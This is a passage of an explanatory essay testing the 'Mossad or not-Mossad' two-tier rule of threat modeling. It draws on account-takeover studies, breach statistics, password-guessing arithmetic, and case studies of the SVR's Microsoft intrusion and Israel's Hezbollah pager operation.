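# Ordinary attackers and intelligence agencies: the two-tier rule in threat modeling

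## The rule and what it assumes

The two-tier rule is an informal maxim of computer security that divides attackers into ordinary ones, whom a few simple precautions will stop, and intelligence agencies, whom nothing within a normal defender's reach will stop. The best-known version is a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens (2014) in *This World of Ours*, a comic essay for *;login:*, the magazine of the computing association USENIX. Mickens wrote that you are dealing either with the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, or with "not-Mossad". Practitioners repeat the line because it seems to settle how much security is enough. Most people take from it a short list of precautions and the belief that they can stop worrying about the rest.

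The rule is a very crude threat model. A threat model is a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can do, and which attacks a defense has to stop. For the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism*, the point of making one is to work out which measures suit your own situation, so that you neither chase irrelevant risks nor overpay for protection. 404 Media's *When Your Threat Model Is Being a Moron* has a stark illustration, in two users of the encrypted messaging app Signal. One is texting a partner about dinner. The other is the US Secretary of Defense, who with other senior officials discussed bombing plans for Yemen in a Signal chat and sent them to someone who should not have had them. The app is the same in both cases, but a foreign state that can hack smartphones belongs only in the second person's threat model. (No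 threat model helps much with the mistake the officials actually made.)

The easy precautions, called "basic care" here, are unique passwords, a second login factor, prompt software updates and caution with unexpected messages. A second login factor is a further proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from an app or a small hardware key. Caution with messages mostly guards against phishing, in which an attacker poses as someone trustworthy so that the victim types a password into a fake page or opens a harmful file. Updates close flaws that the software's maker has found and fixed, but not zero-days, which are flaws that attackers can use before the maker knows of them or has a fix. An attacker with a zero-day can therefore get into a device even if its owner has taken all these precautions. The two-tier rule leaves out intermediate attackers, who defeat basic care but lack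 an intelligence agency's budget, patience or legal cover.

### A joke about passwords

Mickens was a distributed systems researcher at Microsoft when he wrote the essay, which makes fun of other researchers. He complains that they study exotic attacks while staying safe day to day remains unbearable. One of his examples is a demonstration that a pacemaker can be controlled with a garage door opener and a Pringles can. He jokes, with a made-up statistic, that this endangers the 0.002% of people who have both a pacemaker and bitter enemies among electronics hobbyists. He wants an automatic way to make strong passwords that he can remember, and he compares security researchers who work on anything else to wartime physicists who study how bumblebees fly when they could be building radar. Experts tell him to think of a different vivid image for every website, but he can't keep the images straight.

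The rule appears in the middle of the essay, as a corrective to the threat model section of the typical security paper, which the essay likens to the script of a paranoid telenovela. If your attacker is not the Mossad, "you'll probably be fine" with a good password and if you don't reply to spam. If your attacker is the Mossad, you will die. The essay jokes that its agents would be undeterred by your encrypted web connection, and would replace your phone with a piece of uranium shaped like a phone, then hold a press conference to deny it. Most of the essay is about the burden that defenses place on the people who have to live with them. It mocks schemes that need a worldwide system for verifying who owns which encryption key, and schemes that need programmers to attach security labels to every variable, because people will take the first shortcut they see.

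People who repeat the line tend to leave out the word "probably" and a figure, captioned "Threat models", that lists three threats where the text names two adversaries. The first threat is an ex-girlfriend or ex-boyfriend who breaks into your email and publishes your correspondence with the My Little Pony fan club; the solution is strong passwords. The second is organized criminals who use your account to send spam; the solution is strong passwords and enough common sense to ignore herbal Viagra advertisements. The third is the Mossad "doing Mossad things", for which Mickens suggests magical amulets, or faking your own death and moving into a submarine, and adds that neither will work. So even within the joke, the not-Mossad tier is a mixed group. A former partner has a personal motive and may know a good deal about the victim, while a spammer has neither advantage and relies on targeting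 many people. Presumably they share a tier only because the remedies for both look easy.

Mickens's passage is a joke, but the view in it is worth testing because people hold it and act on it. When Schneier (2015) reposted the passage on his blog "for your amusement", in *Mickens on Security*, one reader told the others to find a sense of humor, since this was a comic rant and not a security proposal. That reader had a point, and nobody should hold Mickens to the passage as a theorem. But another reader, who signed as Evan, saw in it a simplified form of Schneier's own serious argument that good practice keeps out the curious and the poorly funded, and that the best defense against a rich country's agencies is to be unimportant to them.

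### Two relatives with different morals

Schneier (1996) had drawn a similar line long before, in the *Preface to the Second Edition* of his textbook *Applied Cryptography*. He divided cryptography into the kind that will stop your kid sister from reading your files and the kind that will stop major governments, and said his book was about the second kind. These adversaries are roughly those of the later joke, but Schneier drew the opposite conclusion. For decades, he wrote, only militaries had cryptography that could resist other militaries. Twenty years of public academic research had changed that, and a layperson could now use methods that might hold against the most powerful agencies for years to come. He also thought that average people needed these methods, because they might be planning a political campaign, having an affair, or living in a country that does not respect its citizens'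 privacy.

Schneier later took back much of this. In the preface to *Secrets and Lies*, he explains that he wrote that book partly to correct the earlier one. The mathematics was as strong as before, but as a consultant he kept finding the weak points elsewhere, in hardware, software, networks and people. A poor operating system or one bad password could make a sound cipher irrelevant, so an agency that cannot break the encryption attacks those weak points instead.

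Schneier partly agrees with Mickens. He wrote in 2025 that if the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, wants to get into someone's phone, it can, and encryption won't help. But it can do this only to a limited number of people. Encryption does protect against mass surveillance, the collection of data without a particular target. This complicates the rule, because the same agency belongs in both tiers. It may be unstoppable for someone it targets, but a free app keeps it from reading the messages of the much larger number of people whose data it would collect in bulk, though not from learning whom they write to and when.

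The British government wrote something like the two-tier rule into administrative policy. The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications* (2013) took effect on 2 April 2014, three months after Mickens's essay. More than 700,000 civil servants and military personnel were using the new markings, according to the official notice, *Whitehall starts using simpler security classifications*. The three markings are OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. Most government information is OFFICIAL and needs protection from attackers with "bounded capabilities and resources", much like those a large private company faces. The policy's examples are hacktivists, single-issue pressure groups, investigative journalists, competent individual hackers and most criminals. SECRET information needs protection from some state actors and some highly capable organized crime groups, including from attacks tailored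 to the target. TOP SECRET information needs protection from advanced states, which are assumed to spend heavily over long periods and combine human agents with technical attacks.

The boundary above OFFICIAL resembles the one between not-Mossad and Mossad, but the reasoning is different. Mickens jokes about what is possible, while the Cabinet Office explains what it thinks is worth buying. In an annex dated April 2013, which reappears in HM Government's *Government Security Classifications* (2018), the Cabinet Office concedes that foreign intelligence services may well target OFFICIAL information. It has decided not to pay for assured protection against them, and calls the result "proportionate not guaranteed protection". Ordinary commercial products should still make theft "very difficult, time consuming and expensive", so a defender who gives up on certainty can get quite a lot of protection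 for the money.

The policy also has a middle tier, which the joke lacks. The SECRET tier covers some crime groups along with some states, and HM Government's *Guidance 1.5* for security advisors warns against counting on assured protection from the most capable states even there. The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) moves further from a clean split, dropping the word "bounded" from the OFFICIAL threat profile and adding "state actors" to the list. The stated hope is to make OFFICIAL information a "hard target", which means thwarting attackers who use well-known techniques and trying to detect those who use advanced ones. That aim is sensible only if some of the listed states use well-known techniques.

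### The rule as a spending decision

The Cabinet Office's reasoning suggests how to turn the joke into something precise enough to be wrong. Treat it as advice about what to buy. A defender should buy a defense d when

Σᵢ pᵢ × Lᵢ × rᵢ(d) > c(d)

Here i indexes the possible attackers, pᵢ is the chance that attacker i strikes in a given year, Lᵢ is the loss if the attack succeeds, rᵢ(d) is the share of that loss the defense prevents, and c(d) is what the defense costs per year. The left side is the loss the defender can expect to avoid.

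The idea is old. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979) had US federal agencies estimate a yearly loss for each threat to their computers by multiplying its impact in dollars by its frequency, then weigh safeguards against the total. Soo Hoo's *How Much Is Enough*, an essay on computer security as risk management, compares this method to the American judge Learned Hand's 1947 test for negligence, under which a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of the injury times its gravity.

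The following numbers are invented. They describe a private person with some savings who is considering a bundle of basic precautions plus one stronger measure.

| Attacker | Chance per year (p) | Loss (L) | Share prevented (r) | Yearly value of the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | 0.1 | $5,000 | 0.9 | $450 |
| Intermediate attacker | 0.002 | $200,000 | 0.5 | $200 |
| Intelligence agency | 0.000001 | $1,000,000 | 0.01 | $0.01 |

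Defending against the agency is worth one cent a year to this person, who is right to ignore it because an attack is so unlikely, not because resistance is futile, as the joke has it. The chance times the loss comes to $1 a year, so even a perfect defense would be worth only $1. For an exiled dissident, it matters a great deal whether a defense can work. Raising the chance of attack to 0.05 raises the expected loss to $50,000 a year, so a defense that prevents 1% of it is worth $500, and one that prevents 20% is worth $10,000. The claim that nothing can be done therefore matters only to the people whom agencies actually pursue, and if it is false, it harms them most.

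The two-tier rule can cost an ordinary person money because it leaves out intermediate attackers. Each added safeguard should save at least as much as it costs. Suppose that basic care prevents the whole $450 loss in the thief's row and a stronger measure prevents the whole $200 loss in the row below, as one would expect if intermediate attackers are by definition those who get past basic care. Suppose also that the stronger measure costs $100 a year. Someone who considers only thieves and agencies would reject it, because it adds nothing against thieves and saves at most a cent against agencies. Once intermediate attackers are counted, the measure saves twice what it costs.

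The middle row is also the hardest to fill in. The National Bureau of Standards thought estimates within a factor of ten were good enough for most purposes. That is tolerable for the thief, because thefts are common enough to count. It hardly matters for the agency, since even an estimate a hundred times too low would leave the defense worth only $1. But a tenfold error in the middle row moves the value of the stronger measure to $20 or $2,000, below or above its $100 price. Schneier (2008), in *Security ROI*, gives the example of a chlorine plant guarding against a terrorist attack, where plausible guesses about the cost and odds of an explosion justify spending anything from $10 to $100,000 a year. The lowest frequency on the 1979 scale was once in 300 years, so an analyst who rounded the agency in the table up to it would put the yearly exposure at about $3,000 instead of $1.

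Adding everything up can also give frequent small losses and rare ruinous ones the same total, which Soo Hoo regards as the main drawback of the 1979 measure. Before any defense, the thief in the table costs $500 a year on average and the intermediate attacker $400, but a theft means a bad month, while the intermediate attacker could cost someone the family house. Anyone who could not absorb a $200,000 loss should give the middle row more weight than its average implies. On the other side of the inequality, c(d) has to include time and annoyance as well as money, and Mickens's complaint about passwords belongs there. If people abandon a precaution after a week, it no longer prevents any losses.

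Soo Hoo also ran a model of this general type on the public data then available, and the results supported only the cheapest additional safeguards. This is about as close as anyone in this early literature came to calculating the first half of the rule. He called the conclusion very weak because the data were anecdotal and many experts thought the data understated computer crime.

### Four assumptions

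For the two-tier rule to give the right answer in general, and not just for one lucky set of numbers, four things have to be true:

1. Basic care stops ordinary attackers.
2. Nothing affordable stops intelligence agencies.
3. Nobody important lies between the two.
4. A defender can tell which tier an attacker belongs to, and the attacker stays there.

The claim about basic care is that r is close to 1 for ordinary attackers. A large email provider can measure this by comparing how often thieves take over accounts with and without a second login factor. But if every attacker who gets past basic care counts as "not ordinary", the claim is true by definition. The claim about agencies has the same problem if their failed operations never count as real attempts. Analysts therefore have to sort attackers into tiers by their resources and backing before looking at whether they succeeded.

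For agencies, the claim is that r is close to 0 whatever a normal defender buys. A single failed operation would refute the joke as Mickens worded it, but would not change much for anyone deciding what to buy. Buyers need to know whether affordable measures prevent a worthwhile share of the harm, including by detecting intrusions early. The formula favors the rule too much in one respect, because it treats p, the chance of attack, as fixed. One reader who replied to Schneier's repost argued that encryption is meant to raise the agencies' costs until they can manage only targeted surveillance. If so, encryption works by lowering p, and it can be well worth having even if r is zero for the few who remain targets.

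The rule assumes that no important attackers fall between its two tiers. Any number of intermediate attackers may exist, as long as the total expected loss from them is small. Another reader of the repost doubted this and pointed to Sony and Target, two companies whose poor security had hurt many people without the Mossad being involved. Analysts who guard especially valuable things tend to agree that two tiers are too few. The research organization RAND, for example, uses five grades of attacker for the theft of AI models.

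The last assumption is easy to miss because it is implicit in the joke. Defenders choose their precautions before an attack, often without knowing who will attack them, and victims may not find out afterward either. Attackers' abilities also change. Evan, the reader who took the joke for a simplified version of Schneier, expected the line between the tiers to blur as current and former intelligence staff sold their techniques to criminals and private companies, until products appeared on grey or black markets. He also expected states to target more private firms because of the data they hold or the products they make. In the formula, r then falls for attackers who used to be ordinary, and p rises for defenders whom no agency used to care about. A defender can also change tiers by taking a government job and keeping the same phone, even if no attacker does anything new.

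## Passwords and account theft: how much basic care stops

The most detailed public evidence on whether basic care stops ordinary attackers comes from Google and covers attempts to take over email accounts in 2018. Most of the attackers already had the right password, so Mickens's advice to choose a good password and not reply to spam had already failed.

### What a second check stops

When someone signs in to a Google account from an unfamiliar device or country, Google may ask for further proof of identity, such as a code texted to the owner's phone. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) measured how often these checks keep thieves out. The researchers, from Google and New York University, used records of attacks and stolen passwords to identify attackers' login attempts from February to May 2018. They then noted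 which check Google had shown and whether the attacker passed it.

Bots, programs that try leaked or guessed passwords on huge numbers of accounts, made 300,000 of the attempts. Phishers with stolen passwords made another 50,867. The remaining 453 were attempts on 214 accounts that somebody had singled out. The table gives the percentage of attempts that failed, with 95% margins of error. An attempt counts as failed if the attacker gave up or asked for a different check.

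| Check | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100 ± 25 | 100 ± 28 | 2 of 2 attempts |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100 ± 1 | 99 ± 1 | 90 ± 9 |
| Code by text message | 100 ± 1 | 96 ± 1 | 76 ± 6 |
| Code to a backup email address | 100 ± 1 | 92 ± 3 | no figure |
| Naming the recovery phone number | 100 ± 16 | 26 ± 1 | 50 ± 20 |
| Naming the last login location | 100 ± 28 | 10 ± 2 | no figure |

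Almost any check defeats a bot. Phishers easily get past the questions at the bottom of the table, because a fake page that asks for a password can also ask for a phone number and home town. Codes are harder, since the phisher has to pass them on to the real site before they expire. Doerfler and colleagues think prompts do better than text messages because a prompt shows what sort of device is signing in and from where, so the victim may notice something is wrong. A text message contains only a code, and a victim who has typed a password into a fake page will often type the code there too.

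The 100% block rate for security keys, which are hardware second factors, is based on very few cases. The margins of error are wide enough that the true rate against bots or bulk phishing could be around 75%, and only two targeted attempts were made against accounts protected by a key. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019), Google's public summary of the research, adds that targeted phishing caught nobody who used only security keys, but it does not give the number of such users. The way a key works is a better reason for confidence than either figure. It checks the address of the site requesting the login, so a lookalike page gets nothing it can use, even if it fools the user.

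Together, Google's automatic defenses blocked more than 99.99% of the bots' attempts and 92% of the attacks that began with phishing. The assumption is therefore nearly true for ordinary attackers, as long as basic care includes a second factor. A strong password alone would not have protected the phishing victims, who had given theirs to the attackers. A unique password would have stopped the bots that were trying passwords leaked from other sites.

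The protection can inconvenience users. Thomas and Moscicki report an experiment in which 38% of users did not have their phone with them when Google asked for it. Only about half of the challenged sign-ins succeeded at the first sitting, but 97% of users got into their accounts within a week. That is slightly better than the rate for people who needed only a password, so the inconvenience seems to be mostly delay.

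These findings are observational. Google shows each user the strongest check that the account allows, and people who register a phone may be more careful in other ways. Still, Stibbe, Ruiter and colleagues, working outside Google, found something similar when they deliberately leaked Gmail account details in posts that promised different numbers of accounts and access to other platforms. The bigger promise drew more and faster attempts, but the hijackers fully entered only 12 accounts because most of them did not complete the second factor.

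The 2018 figures may overstate how well the weaker checks work today. *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (Campobasso and Allodi, 2020) describes a criminal service that sells user profiles containing passwords, cookies (the small files that keep a browser logged in), and the technical fingerprint of the victim's device. A buyer can load a profile and pass for the victim's computer. Google's checks appear only when a sign-in looks suspicious, and buyers use these profiles to avoid that.

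### Hackers for hire

Doerfler and colleagues took the 214 targeted accounts in Google's data from a companion study of hackers who break into email accounts for a fee, so the attackers were probably not spies. The researchers did not know the technique in every case, but many attacks involved spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to one person. Anyone with a grudge and a few hundred dollars can hire one of these hackers. They are intermediate attackers, who pick their victims and keep trying.

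For that study, *Hack for Hire*, Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues posed as customers and approached 27 such services. They invented the victims and gave them websites, associates and Gmail accounts that used text-message codes. Ten services never replied, and another twelve never attacked the accounts, though one of the twelve demanded money to decrypt a password it had not stolen. The other five attacked, and three of them logged in.

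Four of the five services relied on phishing. They sent each victim about ten messages over up to 25 days, posing as Google, a bank, a government office or a colleague. When the text-message check stopped two of the services, they sent a new fake page that also asked for the code. Because the researchers played the victims and typed in the code, the experiment shows what these hackers can do with a cooperative victim but doesn't measure how often real people cooperate.

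The three successful services all used the same automated login process, so Google could recognize their attacks on real people. It found 372 targeted accounts in seven months of 2018. The hackers tried each account a median of seven times and produced a valid text-message code for 34% of the accounts.

That figure is lower than the table suggests. If every try had an independent 24% chance of getting past a text-message check, at least one of seven tries would succeed about 85% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the two studies cover somewhat different sets of attempts and some tries met other checks. But it suggests that persistence helps these attackers less than expected, presumably because people who recognize the first message as a trick often recognize later ones too.

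Services also roughly doubled their fee when they learned that an account had a second factor. One service's advertised price for hacking a Gmail account rose from $123 in 2017 to $384 in October 2018. Mirian and colleagues attribute such increases partly to better defenses. A measure that fails a quarter of the time can still protect people by making the attack too expensive for some customers.

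The market for hackers for hire was small. Thomas and Moscicki estimate that one user in a million faces this level of risk, while Mirian and colleagues cite a count of more than 12 million users reached by phishing kits each year. Most people can therefore leave hackers for hire out of their threat model with little added risk. The risk is much higher for a journalist or someone in a bitter lawsuit, and a security key is cheap and probably very effective against the phishing that most of these services relied on. It would not stop malware that takes over a logged-in browser, an approach that one of the five services tried unsuccessfully.

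### When a stronger password adds nothing

The best justification for the two-tier rule is the difference between two situations in which a password has to resist guessing. In the first, an attacker guesses at the live login page, where the site can slow the guesses down or lock the account. In the second, an attacker has stolen the site's password file and guesses on their own machines. A well-run site stores a hash of each password rather than the password itself. A hash is a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. The thief hashes one guess after another and looks for a match, and the site cannot interfere.

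Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot (2014), in *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research*, estimate that a password must survive about 10⁶ guesses to resist an attacker at the login page and about 10¹⁴ to resist one who has stolen the password file. Making a password that meets the first threshold a thousand or a million times stronger is mostly wasted effort, because it adds almost nothing at the login page and an attacker with the stolen file can still guess it.

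A password of n random lowercase letters has 26ⁿ possibilities, so an attacker who makes G different guesses finds it with probability G/26ⁿ, up to a maximum of 1.

| Random lowercase letters | Possibilities | Chance of falling to 10⁶ guesses | Chance of falling to 10¹⁴ guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.6 × 10⁵ | certain | certain |
| 6 | 3.1 × 10⁸ | 0.3% | certain |
| 8 | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 0.0005% | certain |
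| 10 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | practically zero | 71% |
| 12 | 9.5 × 10¹⁶ | practically zero | 0.1% |

Lengthening a password from four letters to six almost removes the danger of someone guessing it at the login page. Going from six to eight makes it 676 times harder to guess but removes only a 0.3% risk. Protection against a stolen file takes about twelve letters. These figures apply only to random letters. People who choose their own passwords tend to choose the same ones, and attackers try the popular ones first, so an eight-letter password like "sunshine" would be guessed quickly, whether at the login page or from a stolen file.

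A follow-up article, *Pushing on String*, calls the range between the thresholds the "don't care" region. It considers an administrator protecting a whole company's passwords, and observes that firms with strict rules about password composition seem to fare no better than firms without them. An intruder who has cracked enough of a company's accounts can already reach most of what matters, so a rule that keeps some of the remaining passwords safe may not protect the company.

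A two-tier rule is rational under these conditions because, in the expected-loss formula, extra strength between the lower and upper thresholds raises the cost of the defense but barely changes the share of loss it prevents. A sensible person therefore either stops just above the lower threshold or goes past the upper one.

The gap depends on how sites are built, and it can close from either end. Suppose a thief can spend 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, on one password. At ten million guesses a second, that makes 10¹⁴ guesses. If the site uses a hash deliberately made a thousand times slower to compute, the thief can make only 10¹¹ guesses. That is still enough to find a random six-letter password, but it finds an eight-letter one only about half the time, so the two extra letters now help. At the other end, if a login page doesn't limit guessing, an online attacker can make far more than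 a million guesses. With a billion, the attacker is certain to find the six-letter password but has only a 0.5% chance of finding the eight-letter one.

Attackers can also guess passwords without a login page, as when someone steals an encrypted laptop. They then differ only in their time and computing power, which range continuously from a casual thief's to a government's, so each added letter defeats a few more of them. Florêncio and colleagues point out that strength above the online threshold is useless if a site stores its passwords in plain text, or encrypts them in a way that a thief can reverse, because the thief can then read them.

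Ordinary criminals steal and trade password files, so the attacker on the far side of the gap need not be an intelligence agency. The defense is also within reach, since a password manager, a program that makes up passwords and remembers them, can produce twelve random letters as easily as six. Passwords therefore support the idea that a middle level of effort can be pointless, but not that greater effort is hopeless.

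The login checks that Google studied have no such gap. Replacing text-message codes with prompts cuts the success rate of targeted attacks from 24% to 10%, and a security key probably cuts it further. Each stronger check helps because attackers vary in skill and patience. Someone who applied the logic of the password gap here would stop at text-message codes and miss an easy improvement.

### How intruders get into organizations

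Companies and public bodies have to protect more than their logins. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Among breaches not caused by employees' errors or misuse, intruders got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of cases, by phishing in 16% and by abusing login credentials in 13%. In another 6% they used pretexting, which means inventing a story, often over the phone, to talk someone into helping. This was the first time in the report's 19-year history that software flaws ranked first.

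The fall in credential abuse is partly due to a change in how breaches are counted, since Security Point Break (2026) notes that Verizon had begun to count pretexting separately. Intruders can also still use stolen credentials once they are inside. Stolen credentials played a part at some stage in 36% of breaches, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a security company's digest of Verizon's report.

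Prompt updating is part of basic care, and many organizations do not manage it. The most urgent flaws to fix are those the US government lists as already in use by attackers. Verizon found that organizations fully fixed only 26% of these in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organization also had 50% more of these flaws. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) blames slow patching for the rise in exploited flaws, and notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for new ones. If that is right, many of these breaches happened because basic care was missing rather than because it failed, though some of the flaws must have been zero-days.

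A careful organization can also suffer from someone else's carelessness. Suppliers and other third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches. Only 23% of the third-party organizations that Verizon examined had fully fixed missing or badly configured second factors on their cloud accounts.

More recent figures suggest the same thing. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026), from the security arm of an insurer, covers ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. In the third quarter of 2026, attackers got in by exploiting an internet-facing service in 28% of the cases with a known entry point, twice the previous quarter's share. An insurer's cases are a narrower sample than Verizon's, and one quarter is a short period.

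Organized crime was behind 87% of the breaches by outsiders in Verizon's 2026 data, and state-affiliated groups were behind 15%, according to Positive Technologies. These figures total more than 100%, so some breaches evidently count under both headings. The state-affiliated share was also 15% in Verizon's 2025 data. ASIS International reports that state-sponsored attackers in that year's data had a financial motive in 28% of their incidents. An attacker who works for a government and also steals money does not fit neatly into either of Mickens's tiers.

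Espionage is a much more common motive for breaches in some sectors than in others. It was a motive in 71% of breaches at utilities, 33% in public administration, 15% in manufacturing and 2% in healthcare. Verizon lists no espionage among more than 7,000 breaches of small and medium-sized businesses. A dentist's office can reasonably plan for criminals alone, but a power company also has to plan for spies.

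All these percentages describe successful attacks, and nobody knows how many attempts failed, so unlike Google's data, they cannot show what share of attacks basic care stops. They also come from whatever cases reach Verizon's nearly one hundred contributors, which include police forces, insurers and firms that investigate breaches. Verizon warns that differences between industries partly reflect reporting rules and outside scrutiny. The state-linked share could be too high or too low. If basic care stops criminals more often than spies, states will make up a larger share of the successes than of the attempts. But the sample probably misses more espionage than extortion, because a ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, while a spy tries to stay unnoticed.

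State-linked intruders seem to rely more on software flaws than other attackers do. According to the security company DomainTools, Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report found that intruders exploited a flaw to get in in about 70% of breaches motivated by espionage, compared with 20% of all breaches. But intelligence agencies sometimes get in by guessing a weak password.

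## Two operations by intelligence agencies: the Microsoft intrusion and the Lebanon pagers

In late November 2023, Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, got into Microsoft's corporate network by guessing a password. Israel's Mossad secretly built pagers and sold them to Hezbollah, the Iran-backed armed group in Lebanon, and in September 2024 thousands of them exploded on their users. The two-tier rule rests on the assumption that no affordable defense stops an intelligence agency. The pager operation nearly fits that assumption, but a second login factor would have blocked the SVR's route into Microsoft.

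### A forgotten test account

Microsoft (2024) announced the intrusion on January 19, 2024, a week after discovering it, and its security researchers published the technical details six days later. The researchers call the intruders Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments identify as the SVR. The group began with a password spray, trying a few popular passwords on each of many accounts so that no single account showed a suspicious number of failures. It kept the spray small and sent it through home internet connections that ordinary people were also using. Eventually it guessed the password of an old test account that had no second login factor.

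A password spray works because an organization has many accounts and the attacker needs only one. Suppose, for illustration, that one account in 200 has a password among the five most popular. Trying those five passwords on a single account then succeeds 0.5% of the time, but trying them on each of 500 accounts has about a 92% chance of finding at least one match (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰). Limits on guessing do little to prevent this, since five guesses spread over several days will rarely lock an account. If a second factor protects all but five of the accounts, the attacker's chance falls to about 2.5%.

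The group used the test account to take over an old test application that somebody had given extensive rights in Microsoft's corporate network. Such an application can act under its own permissions, without a person logging in each time. The group created more applications, made a new user account to approve them, and used the old application's rights to give them access to company mailboxes. It then copied messages and attachments from a small percentage of corporate accounts, including those of senior executives and of legal and cybersecurity staff. At first it was looking for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft's security team detected the intrusion on January 12, after about seven weeks, and traced the group's activity through mailbox access logs.

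Basic care would have stopped the intrusion at the first step. A long random password would not have been on the attackers' list, and a second factor would have kept them out even with the right password. Prompt updates and caution with messages would have made no difference, because the group exploited no flaw in Microsoft's products and, as far as the company has said, tricked nobody. Routine administration could have blocked or revealed the later steps. Microsoft could have deleted the old application or removed its rights, and set an alarm to go off when a new application gained access to mailboxes. Schneier (2024), in *Microsoft Executives Hacked*, called the affair "nutty" and asked how a test account could reach executives' email at all.

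Microsoft says its current policy would require a second factor on such an account, but it declined to tell the trade news site TechTarget why this one had none. TechTarget also noted that Microsoft had already published research on very similar attacks. In September 2022, Microsoft described intruders who got into accounts without a second factor and then set up malicious applications to reach a victim's email system. It reported similar activity on December 12, 2023, when the SVR was already reading its executives' mail. The attackers in the December report were after money, so the SVR had got into Microsoft with methods that ordinary criminals also used.

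These details come from the victim, Microsoft, which had an interest in stressing how well funded its attacker was. It did stress this, and wrote that the traditional balance between security and business risk was "simply no longer sufficient". But its admissions about the account are embarrassing enough to be believable, and a second factor would have been worth the cost under the traditional balance too. The expensive part for a company of that size is finding every forgotten account and application. Microsoft promised to bring its old systems up to current standards even where this disrupted existing business, and that disruption may help explain why it had not done so before.

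### Old flaws and patience

A much larger Chinese campaign also relied on avoidable weaknesses, which makes it less likely that the SVR was simply lucky. Since at least 2021, state-sponsored intruders have broken into telephone and internet companies, hotels, transport firms, and government and military networks around the world, often through the routers that direct their traffic. Security companies call much of this activity Salt Typhoon. The stolen data can help Chinese intelligence services learn who their targets talk to and where they travel.

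Agencies from thirteen countries signed NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory on the campaign. They report that the intruders have had "considerable success" with publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and that investigators have not seen them use a zero-day. The advisory lists five flaws to fix first, including one from 2018 that some router owners had evidently left open for years.

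The intruders may have used zero-days that the agencies did not see. The agencies concede that they often don't know how the intruders first got in, and a zero-day is presumably harder to recognize afterward than a famous old flaw. Still, known flaws were enough for a great many break-ins, and prompt updates would have closed them. Updating late is less useful, because these intruders often change a router's settings so that they can return. Verizon's finding that spies exploit software flaws more often than other intruders do is compatible with this, because a flaw can be public and have a free fix long before a spy uses it.

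In January 2016, Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, gave a talk at the USENIX Enigma conference on how to frustrate attackers like him, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (Joyce, 2016). *Head of NSA's Elite Hacking Unit* (Ferran, 2016) reports him saying that against large corporate networks "persistence and focus will get you in" without zero-days, and that other routes are easier, less risky and often more productive. Joyce said many people overestimate how much states rely on zero-days. His teams study a network until they know it better than the people who built it, then wait for a weakness to appear. He warned against lowering defenses even briefly, because a patient attacker will be watching.

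The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016) lists the mundane weaknesses Joyce described: administrators' passwords left in scripts, suspicious activity that nobody noticed in the logs, and networks with no internal barriers. When NSA staff tested a network, reported the problems and came back two years later, they often found the same ones. Joyce also said that few things frustrated his hackers more than being inside a network, knowing where their target was, and having no path to it. An old test application with access to executives' mailboxes is such a path.

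An intelligence officer's public advice deserves some suspicion. Schneier, in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, found the talk full of good information but thought the most important question was why the NSA had put Joyce on stage. The agency may have done so because it also protects American networks, and Joyce had worked on that side of it. It may also have wanted people to worry less about its zero-days. But in the Russian and Chinese operations years later, rival services behaved much as Joyce had said. His claim was also limited to big networks, which have thousands of ways in. A single phone has far fewer, which is one reason spyware that states buy relies more on rare flaws.

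### The pagers

The Mossad began putting explosives into walkie-talkies at about the time Mickens joked about a uranium phone. Two retired agents, masked and using false names, described the work in CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*. Much of the other public information comes from anonymous officials. One of the retired agents said that Israel wants its enemies to feel vulnerable, so he and his colleagues had a reason to make the agency sound unstoppable.

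According to The Washington Post (2024), the Mossad began getting the walkie-talkies into Lebanon in 2015 and for nine years used them only to listen to Hezbollah, keeping the explosives in reserve. Hezbollah bought more than 16,000, by the retired agents' count. But fighters wore them in combat vests, and the Mossad wanted something that people would carry all day. In 2022 it learned that Hezbollah was buying pagers from Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, and began to design its own.

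Hezbollah would not knowingly buy from Israel or its allies, so the Mossad hid its role behind front companies in Budapest and Sofia, according to The Times of Israel's *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised*, a summary of *New York Times* reporting. Gold Apollo licensed its brand to people who said they wanted to design their own products. The company's chairman was unimpressed by the bulky new pager but put it on his website, which made it look genuine. He says he knew nothing of the plot.

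The pager and its battery had no history. Reuters' *How Hezbollah was fooled into purchasing explosive pagers* reports that somebody invented one, with online battery shops, a promotional video, and forum posts praising a battery that was not on sale anywhere. A former Israeli intelligence officer told Reuters that a buyer who looks a product up and finds nothing will get suspicious. The offer came from a saleswoman whom Hezbollah already trusted. According to the retired agents and the Post's officials, she didn't know whom she was working for. By September 2024, Hezbollah's members were carrying about 5,000 of the pagers.

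A thin sheet of plastic explosive lay between the battery's two cells, with a detonator that contained no metal. According to Reuters' sources, Hezbollah put pagers through airport security scanners, which raised no alarm. Israeli officials told the Post they believed Hezbollah had also taken some apart. At some point it noticed that the batteries were running down too fast, but it was still handing out pagers a few hours before the attack.

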